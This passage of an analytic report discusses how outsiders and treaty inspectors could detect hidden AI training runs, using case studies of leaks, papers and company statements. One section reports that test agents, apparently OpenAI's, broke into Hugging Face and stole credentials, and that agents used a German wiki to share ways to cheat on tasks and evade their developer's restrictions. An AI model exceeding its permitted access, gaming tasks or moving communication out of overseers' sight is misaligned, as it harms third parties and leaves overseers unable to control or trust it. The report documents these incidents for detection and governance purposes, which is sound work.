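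Chinese recruitment may leave fewer signs in the literature. Wu and colleagues found that technical positions at Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American companies. Counting only advertisements that state a figure narrows the gap to 3.4 against 5.5. Nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' engineering openings were for students and recent graduates. A new graduate who has never published can join a secret project without a noticeable stop in publishing, and has few former colleagues who might notice her absence.

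Analysts also have more places to watch in China. Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai appear in 93 per cent of the advertisements that give a location, whereas San Francisco alone accounts for about 85 per cent of those from the leading American developers. Companies outside the AI industry train large models too. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has built one with 560 billion parameters. An analyst who followed only the famous AI laboratories would have missed it until its release.

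Personal contact with foreign researchers has also become more difficult. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. There was reportedly no formal ban. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone.

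In March 2026, according to Wired, the organisers of NeurIPS announced restrictions on institutions under a wide range of American sanctions. The China Association for Science and Technology, an official body, responded by withdrawing travel funding for the conference. The organisers soon narrowed the restrictions, but researchers could reasonably wonder whether they would be welcome. Because travel advice, funding and sanctions can keep Chinese specialists away, a Chinese specialist's absence from an American conference is even weaker evidence than an American's.

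Foreign analysts can learn from papers and open-weight models what Chinese developers could do a few months ago. China's travel restrictions mainly limit conversations at conferences, which might have revealed what those developers are doing now.

### Which signs survive in each setting

The table separates developers that publish their work, companies that keep it proprietary, and projects under state protection. A company can belong in the first column for its released models and in the second for everything else.

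| Sign | Academic and open-weight developers | Proprietary companies | State-protected projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | Detailed, though they appear after the run | Few details of size or data | Absent, or limited to harmless topics |
| Publication silence | Informative if a group used to publish freely | Nearly uninformative | Informative when open researchers are recruited |
| Co-authorship | Current and fairly complete | Patchy; strongest for joint work with universities | Older ties only |
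| Job moves and advertisements | Visible, with projects often named | Visible, but commercial reasons explain most | Advertisements disguised or absent; some moves visible |
| Conference attendance | Useful | Weak, since recruiters and sales staff also attend | Weak, since travel rules affect many researchers |
| Private conversation | Open | Common, but limited by confidentiality terms | Rare and risky |

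The signs of a large hidden run would be strongest at universities, where such a run is least likely. A university group would find it hard to conceal a $140 million computing bill from its colleagues, and hardly any could pay one. Open-weight companies are a more realistic case, because they can afford large runs and are free to stop publishing. But they may also disclose less for reasons unrelated to a hidden run. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in the same year that it released a model without a technical report, and commercial caution is enough to explain both.

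At proprietary companies, job moves and private conversations are the most useful remaining signs. An outsider can learn from them that something large is under way, perhaps months before any announcement. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant gap in public information about how companies use AI systems internally, so even a well-connected outsider would struggle to learn what a model did after training.

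How many authors a state project removes from the literature depends largely on where it recruits. If it hires 100 specialists and stops them from publishing, about 80 active authors will disappear if they come from universities where 80 per cent of researchers publish in a given year, but only about ten if they come from companies where 10 per cent do. A government that recruits from secretive companies could therefore avoid most of the silence that Flyorov noticed, without censoring any journals.

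## Case reports: what outsiders knew about AI models before they were announced

Once an AI company announces a model and reveals roughly when it was trained, anyone can compare what the company was doing with what outsiders knew at the time. For each model, the useful facts are when training ended or staff began using it, when outsiders first had credible information about it, how they got that information, and how much of it was correct. Companies rarely give exact training dates, so some of the intervals between these events are approximate.

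### Press reports: GPT-4 and Q*

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and announced the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. "Finished" probably refers to pre-training, because OpenAI went on testing and adjusting the model. The day after the announcement, Fortune (2023) described six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use.

People expected a GPT-4 long before they had evidence of one, since OpenAI had released three numbered models. In early February 2023, The New York Times reported that the company had spent months testing GPT-4 and planned to release it early that year. The report was correct, but it appeared more than five months after training had ended and less than six weeks before the launch. From 7 February, some members of the public were using a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Microsoft confirmed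 this only on the day OpenAI announced the model.

Rumours about the model's size were much less accurate. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. The figure circulated until Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed it in January 2023. OpenAI has never published the real number. An independent reference page, *GPT-4*, uses an estimate of about one trillion parameters, or 5.7 times the size of GPT-3. If that is right, the rumour was about 100 times too high, even though Feldman had spoken to OpenAI. He may have accurately repeated a plan that the company later dropped.

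Word of OpenAI's next important advance came out in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman and more than 700 employees threatened to quit. On 22 November, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, identified the project as Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems.

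In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which journalists identified as the product of Strawberry. The press had first reported on Q* in November 2023, nearly ten months before outsiders could use o1.

The first report was right that OpenAI had made progress on reasoning and that mathematics was an early sign of it. Its account of the letter is less certain, because The Verge soon quoted a source who denied that the board had received one. The story concerned a method, so it did not show whether OpenAI was carrying out a large training run. The researchers had reportedly written to their own board, so without the crisis the public might have heard nothing about the work that year.

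### Papers: DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the best case for learning about models from papers, because it published its main methods months before releasing the models that made them famous. In January 2024 it described how to divide a model into many small parts, only a few of which work on any one token. In February it introduced a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question, which removes the need for a second large model to judge them. Its V2 paper in May added a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running. V3, released on 26 December, used the January and May methods on a larger scale. R1, released on 20 January 2025, applied the February method to V3.

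R1 still surprised many people. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors reconsidered how many chips advanced AI would need. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model two months earlier, and Zegart and Johnston later studied author records that were already public by then, but, as in the Tuskegee case, few of the people who would have cared had noticed.

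Closer reading would not have revealed the training runs, though. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is about 57 days, so training must have started by the end of October 2024. R1 would have been even harder to notice, because its additional training cost only $294,000, according to DeepSeek.

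The connection between the early papers and the later models is also much clearer in hindsight. AI researchers published many promising methods in 2024, and most did not lead to a famous model. An analyst who predicted a major new model after every promising paper would have been wrong far more often than right.

### Accident: Claude Mythos

The public first learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from a badly configured website. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were open to anyone who searched for them. The company's publishing software made uploaded files public unless the user changed a setting. Two security researchers, one at the company LayerX and the other at the University of Cambridge, had separately found the files.

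According to one file, a draft announcement, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, which was larger and more capable than its existing models, expensive to run, and far ahead of other models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it called "a step change". Some customers already had early access, so a few outsiders knew about the model before the leak.

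The information was accurate because Anthropic had written it. The uncertainty about the model's name also came from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the draft that differed only in whether they called the model Mythos or Capybara. But Nolan did not report how much computing the training run used, where it took place or when.

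Five days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Two such mistakes within a week suggest that any estimate of p, the yearly chance that an insider exposes a secret, should include accidents. However, the draft about Mythos existed only because Anthropic was preparing to launch the model, and a company that meant to keep a model secret would have no reason to write an announcement.

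### Model behaviour: agents on other people's websites

Some OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In July 2026, outsiders had a detailed record of what these agents had done, while OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own.

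Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that intruders had used a malicious dataset to get in, then stole credentials and moved between computer clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and its staff used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. They did not know which model the intruders had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

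OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents, which it had been testing, were probably responsible. Hugging Face had not mentioned a developer's own test as a possible explanation. The method of weighing signs described earlier is weak in such cases, because further evidence cannot raise the probability of an explanation nobody has considered.

The same problem delayed the discovery of agents on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Business Today (2026) reports that the site's moderator noticed the agents' first posts on 2 June, treated them as spam, and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages. Two researchers who had been searching the internet for this kind of activity, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, recognised the posts as messages between AI agents only in late August.

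On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported what the researchers had found. Since May, agents had made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI through three clues:

- About half had names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OAIResearchMar26".
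- Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

The first two clues are fairly weak, because anyone can choose a name and Azure has many customers. Repeated visits by OpenAI's staff to an obscure German website are harder to explain otherwise. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed it only after the Reuters report.

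Other volunteers soon extended the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. His group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. The volunteers could read the messages on most of these sites but could not tell which company was running the agents.

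The posts on DseWiki were about the kind of technical problems that companies use both to train and to test models, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the agents came from a training run or from tests of a finished model.

### Company statements: mathematics from unreleased models

OpenAI has repeatedly revealed unreleased models by publishing their results in mathematics. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year, on slightly stricter criteria, at under 20 per cent. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented proofs by an internal version of Astra, about a month before Astra was released.

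Such statements may describe a version that the public never receives. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 model performed worse than the preview the foundation had tested.

The shortest delay between the start of training and disclosure was 11 days. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* revealed a model that had been in training since 28 August and was still improving. The company claimed that the model had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. This is the only case here in which outsiders clearly learned of a large run before it ended.

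OpenAI did not give the size of the run. It disclosed that its agents had generated about 300 billion tokens while working on this and other problems, but an outsider can't calculate the training compute from that figure. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, which is only an assumption, generating those tokens would have taken about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 1 per cent of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, although reading the agents' messages would have added to the total.

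On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) links the model to the Navier–Stokes result. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or the prompts it had used.

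These manuscripts are better evidence of capability than a company's test score because mathematicians can check them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone found a sign error in a proof, and that it revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results had versions that a computer could verify.

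OpenAI had announced the model four weeks before the manuscripts, so outsiders did not discover it through them. The manuscripts are also of little use for studying researcher networks, because an AI system wrote them and they have no human co-authors to show who had joined the project or where they had worked before.

### A rumour about two Millennium problems

OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem after people there heard a false rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic, had been studying related equations for almost a year. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to the summary of Buckmaster's statement in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

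Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved either of them. Their result concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and many mathematicians regard it as a step towards Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted the pair after completing its own proof on 6 September. By then it had spent millions of dollars on computing, its chief research officer told reporters (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*).

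In this case, word of an unpublished result involving one company's employee reached a rival in 17 days. The people who passed it on were right that someone had made an important discovery, but they exaggerated it. How much else they passed on is disputed. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI adopted his approach after hearing about it, which OpenAI denies.

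The rumour that an Anthropic employee had solved two of the hardest problems in mathematics could easily have misled someone looking for hidden training runs into thinking that Anthropic had a very powerful secret model. He and Buckmaster had worked with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Willison also suggests that a rumour of a solution may now be enough to make a rival spend millions trying to find it first. A rumour about a hidden training run could similarly prompt competitors to start their own.

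### One case in eight

The table groups the cases by how outsiders first got credible information about the models. DeepSeek's two models count as one case because they share the same early papers.

| Channel | Case | Training or internal use | First credible public word | What outsiders knew | Role of papers or conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press leak | GPT-4 | Trained by August 2022 | Early February 2023 | Release plan correct; size unknown | None known |
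| Press leak | Q*, later o1 | Under development by November 2023 | 22 November 2023 | Progress on reasoning correct; scale unknown | None known |
| Paper | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | V3 in training by the end of October 2024 | Methods from January 2024; R1 preview in November | Methods correct; no warning of the V3 run | Papers revealed the methods |
| Accident | Claude Mythos | Trained by 26 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | Capability described by the company; size unknown | None |
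| Model behaviour | Hugging Face attack | Agents active in July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Actions known in detail; developer unidentified | None |
| Model behaviour | Agents on DseWiki | Agents active from May 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Developer identified; model unknown | None |
| Company statement | Olympiad model | In use by July 2025 | July 2025 | Test result; design and cost withheld | None |
| Company statement | Navier–Stokes model | In training from 28 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Start date and one major result; size withheld | None at first; manuscripts followed |

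Outsiders learned something from papers in only one of the eight cases, and even then the papers did not reveal a training run. None of the cases is known to have involved a conference. This may understate the role of personal contacts, because journalists protect their sources. The two people who told Reuters about the letter could have been employees or friends of employees.

Eight cases are too few to measure how often papers help. If papers helped in 47 per cent of all cases, a random sample of eight would still include one or none of those cases about 5 per cent of the time. These eight are also not a random sample, because all of them came to light, as Grimes's scandals and the historical programmes did.

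False rumours also distort the evidence because some are easier to find than others. The claims about GPT-4's 100 trillion parameters and the two Millennium problems are easy to find because they concerned famous events. People have less reason to remember a rumour about a model that never appeared. Without a count of such rumours, an analyst can't say how often a story like the one about Q* turns out to be true.

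Timing also limits how useful these leaks are. GPT-4 and Mythos had finished training before the press had credible reports of them, and OpenAI did not say when o1's training ended. A regulator that relied on similar leaks might learn that a company had failed to report a training run, but probably too late to stop the run.

All eight cases also involved companies, most of which wanted customers to use their models eventually. A state hiding a training run would not invite early customers, publish proofs or draft an announcement. The GPT-4, DeepSeek, Mythos, Olympiad and Navier–Stokes cases all depended on a planned launch or a company's decision to publish. The only channels that might also expose a covert run are staff who talk, as they did about Q*, and agents that reach outside websites. The state could keep its agents off the internet, but it would still depend on its staff to stay silent.

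## Treaty verification studies and the proposal to open all frontier research

A state that hides a training run still has to trust its staff to keep the secret, and several groups of scholars have studied how a treaty could exploit that. No treaty limits AI training yet, so their studies can only offer plans. Most of these plans rely heavily on insiders who disclose information and hardly at all on papers, job moves or conferences. A newer proposal would make those weaker signs more useful by opening all frontier research to the public.

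### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues imagine that each state declares its large AI data centres and their uses. Inspectors must then establish that the chips did the declared work, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no undeclared ones exist. A violator needs a gap in only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful violator would build a hidden one and face a 40 per cent chance of being caught.

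A "layer" in this scheme is a method, or a set of similar methods, that could settle all four points by itself. Baker and colleagues identify six:

- Security features inside AI chips, which would record what each chip does.
- Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
- Sensors that measure such things as power use, which inspectors could compare with the declared work.
- Whistleblower programmes.
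- Interviews with staff.
- National intelligence work.

The technical layers have unsolved engineering problems, whereas governments already have experience with informants, interviews and spying. Insiders would also help protect the equipment, because a state that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need engineers, and any of them could report the attempt.

Baker and colleagues place open-source information among 15 supplementary methods, alongside satellite images and inspections of suspect sites. Each method either covers too little or has gaps that a competent violator could clearly exploit, even if inspectors did everything well. News reports and social media posts may reveal a data centre under construction, but probably not if its builders hide it carefully. Public sources may also reveal a forbidden model through its economic, scientific or military effects, but by then the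 model may have done harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. A developer could also delay these signs by using the model only for its own research.

Papers have the same weaknesses. But a supplementary method can push a violator into taking risks elsewhere. For example, a state that builds in an unusual place to avoid detection by satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and that company's staff could reveal the project.

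This ranking is a matter of judgement. It comes from a working paper without formal peer review, based on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and nobody has tested the six layers against a real covert project. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which seems overstated for the three that rely on people. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a covert project, at least one would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. But if half of all covert projects had a small, loyal staff that could defeat all three methods, and any one method would expose the other half, using all three would still expose only 50 per cent.

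### What other studies say about researchers

A year earlier, Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods, none of which involves reading papers. They classify whistleblowers, satellites and customs data as methods a government can use without the suspect state's permission. Interviews are part of inspections at AI developers, which do need permission. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable and to come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. A revealing paper would usually come too late, and a publication silence would be too unreliable.

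Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective" for checking many kinds of claim, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Both studies rely on precedents from other fields, so they differ in judgement rather than evidence.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford. To find hidden computing capacity, five of the eight would protect whistleblowers, and four would use interviews or human intelligence sources. Only two, both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would monitor where researchers work. The Oxford report includes whistleblowers and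 interviews but not employment monitoring. The comparison has no category for papers or conferences.

Papers have a clearer role in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which studies how governments could enforce a ban on certain AI research rather than a limit on training runs. It lists 28 methods and ranks whistleblowers first against covert projects. Scher thinks monitoring public research could work against people who break the rules openly, such as an academic who publishes forbidden results on principle. He also expects the IAEA's practice of reading scientific literature to transfer easily to AI. The Egyptian case supports this limited role for papers, since the scientists whose papers alerted the agency were not hiding their work.

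### What chips and buildings can show

Inspectors can get numbers from physical evidence that they can't get from a researcher network. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the memory they need, so a treaty organisation could count new chips as they left the factory. For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

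That million is roughly the upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is far more chips than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. But if the treaty organisation tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow. The main gap would then be chips bought and hidden before the treaty began, and perhaps only insiders would know about them.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines their description of three sizes of facility with the chip speed assumed earlier.

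| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 9.5 months |

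How well satellites work therefore depends on the treaty's limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, most sites capable of breaking it within a year would be large enough to see, unless their owners tried to hide them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single container of chips could break in less than ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as the limit falls. They also warn that their 10,000-chip threshold for satellite detection depends on one study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

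Electricity records have a similar problem. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A staff member could tell inspectors what the chips were computing, who had ordered the work and whether the managers knew the work was illegal.

A developer can also spread training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect improved methods to let data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together as one large data centre. This is one of their reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Spreading out would make satellite searches and electricity records less useful, but Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and other personnel-based methods could still work because a very dispersed project would involve many accomplices.

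That argument is only partly convincing. If a developer divided 30,000 chips among 60 sites with five technicians at each, 300 more people would know about the machines, but few of them would need to know that all the sites were working on one model. Dispersal would add witnesses to unexplained computers, but not necessarily people who could identify a forbidden run. Small sites also employ fewer people and attract less public attention, so each one leaves less for an investigator to find.

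### From a silence to an inspection

Weak evidence about researchers is most useful when inspectors use it to decide where to look for stronger evidence. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an analyst estimates a 2 per cent chance that a particular state has a covert project. The analyst then notices that 34 of the state's 50 active researchers in one specialty have published nothing for a year, when ten would be normal. If this drop in publishing is ten times as likely with a covert project as without one, the probability rises to 17 per cent.

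The silence shows only that something has changed for these researchers, and an ordinary new employer is still the more likely explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty organisation respond to ambiguous signs in steps, starting by asking the state for clarification. The state might reply that a company had hired the researchers, and the analyst could then check whether that company existed and what it did.

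If the answer is unsatisfactory, a few new affiliations and a former colleague's remark might place several of the researchers in one city. This would make the search much smaller, though it would not show what the researchers are working on. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and one city may have only two or three.

Satellite images then show a building near the city with far more cooling equipment than is usual for its size, and the state has not declared it as a data centre. If analysts would find such a building in 50 per cent of cases with a covert project and in 5 per cent of cases without one, the probability of a covert project rises from 17 to 67 per cent. The images show that the building gives off a great deal of heat, but so would a cryptocurrency mine.

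This calculation assumes that the researchers' silence and the building are independent signs. They would not be if a company had opened both a laboratory and a data centre in the city, because that would explain both. The missing declaration makes this less likely, since a company with nothing to hide would normally have declared the site. Either sign alone would have raised the probability to only 17 per cent, which might not persuade other governments to support an inspection.

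The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for the next step, inspection. Scher explains that a member state can demand to inspect any facility in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse, although no state has used this power. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, turning inspectors away would itself be a violation. Baker and colleagues add that other states could take a refusal as a sign of something worse.

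If the inspectors found 20,000 H100s, that would prove the data centre was undeclared, whatever it had been used for. That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five months. But to prove that a forbidden run had happened, the inspectors would need reliable records from the chips or an explanation from someone who worked there. If they found a cryptocurrency mine instead, the probability of a covert project would fall back to 17 per cent or slightly less, because the researchers' silence would still be unexplained.

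The same investigation might never start if the state had recruited people who did not publish, and it might stop before the inspection if the state had used many small sites. It also requires a treaty organisation that can combine what different analysts know, which Soviet officials failed to do in 1942.

### Opening all frontier research

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China agree to a more ambitious way to make researchers' behaviour informative, called total research transparency. Ajeya Cotra explains the idea in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and measurements of how performance improves with scale. Anyone could also run the same experiments.

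Model weights (parameters), customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would remain secret, even from the researchers. Each government could study the other's research, object to anything it considered dangerous, and try to negotiate a ban.

Cotra argues from her experience at METR, which assesses the risks of AI models. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show that each question was clearly relevant to the risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed.

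Under total transparency, outsiders would not need to know in advance which facts matter. They could also check whether a company was following a rule by looking at its research. Cotra expects researchers at rival companies to be especially good at this, because they understand the work and have a reason to report violations. She adds that transparency would make it much harder for a company to train secret loyalties into models that governments might later depend on.

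Transparency would also remove the most common innocent explanation for a team that stops publishing, which is that it is working on an unannounced training run. Outsiders would see every large run at participating companies. They might notice within weeks if a team stopped producing visible work, because they could follow its code and experiments without waiting for papers.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a team has joined a covert project. At a secretive company today, the team's silence would hardly change that figure. Under total transparency, 60 per cent of teams that join covert projects might disappear from view, compared with only 2 per cent of other teams. A team's disappearance would then raise the probability to 23 per cent. If 10 per cent of other teams disappeared for ordinary reasons, such as career changes and closures, the probability would rise to only 6 per cent.

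This method would work only if the covert project recruited researchers from the open laboratories. A state could instead hire people who had never worked there, who would learn about each improvement from the published research soon after its discovery and publish nothing themselves. The project might also need fewer inventive researchers, since the open laboratories would supply many of the ideas for its engineers to apply. Transparency could therefore make each researcher's disappearance more informative, but fewer researchers would have to disappear.

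### The case for restricting research

Some people who want to delay superintelligence would stop researchers from developing and sharing better methods, rather than open all frontier research. The MIRI draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify.

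The draft includes a research ban because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, would need about five years for the larger run but about a week for the smaller one. A sudden algorithmic discovery could be worse, because governments might have no time to adjust the limits.

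Total transparency would make such discoveries available to everyone, including covert projects. Scher cites decentralised training methods as an example of research that a treaty might ban because the research would undermine verification. If published, those methods could help a state train a large model at sites too small for satellites to find.

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

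A ban would reverse the meaning of many signs. Thousands of researchers would have to stop publishing on the same subjects at once, so the silence of a few hundred who had joined a covert project would not stand out. A new paper on a banned subject would be strong evidence of a violation, but not of a covert project, which would have no reason to publish. To find such a project, investigators might learn more by looking for former AI researchers whose new jobs they couldn't identify. This may explain why MIRI's two proposals are the ones that include employment monitoring.

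Small experiments would be very hard to stop. Scher cites research by his colleague Peter Barnett, who found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. But he points out that many ideas work well in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

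Readers in AI Futures Project's discussion thread on the scenario disagreed about the same issue. One wanted criminal penalties for sharing new methods, and security clearances for the researchers allowed to learn them. This reader argued that AI had advanced mainly because researchers shared their ideas freely, and cited the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another reader claimed that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, which would make controlling chips more important than controlling papers.

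That claim is compatible with Barnett's finding, because he counted methods rather than measuring how much each contributed. Researchers might discover many methods on a few chips but gain most of the benefit only in very large runs. If so, total transparency would be less dangerous as long as governments could find the large clusters. But publishing a method that worked well on a few chips could defeat the treaty.

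One of the scenario's designers replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to restrictions if they had enough political support and someone found a way to limit the harm. Another participant objected that restricted knowledge would still reach both governments. If officials from each country worked in the other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it in secret. The critic accepted that keeping research from foreign powers would encourage them to invest more in their own, but thought the delay was worth it.

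### What transparency would cost

Cotra concedes that total transparency is "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up nearly all the value of their intellectual property. The United States would also surrender much of its lead over China, and the scenario's limits on computing would probably shrink the rest.

These costs could make hidden runs more attractive, even though the rules would make a disappearance easier to notice. A company that had to publish every useful discovery would have a strong reason to keep its best work outside the system, and a government that expected to lose its lead might help it do so.

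Cotra expects the world to settle for a narrower system in which independent auditors examine companies from the inside, and METR is trying to develop one. Auditors with good access could tell an unreported run from a lawful unannounced one, which outsiders usually can't. The public would still see only that the company published little. A state would not invite auditors into a covert project, and a company could hide a run from its auditors unless an employee told them about it.

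## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI workers today

An employee who tells an auditor or an official about a hidden training run may lose her job, her shares in the company and her reputation in a small profession. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law offered him little help. But OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

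That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Someone who wants to reveal a training run faces the same problem, because a company can usually keep one private legally.

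### Who may report what, and to whom

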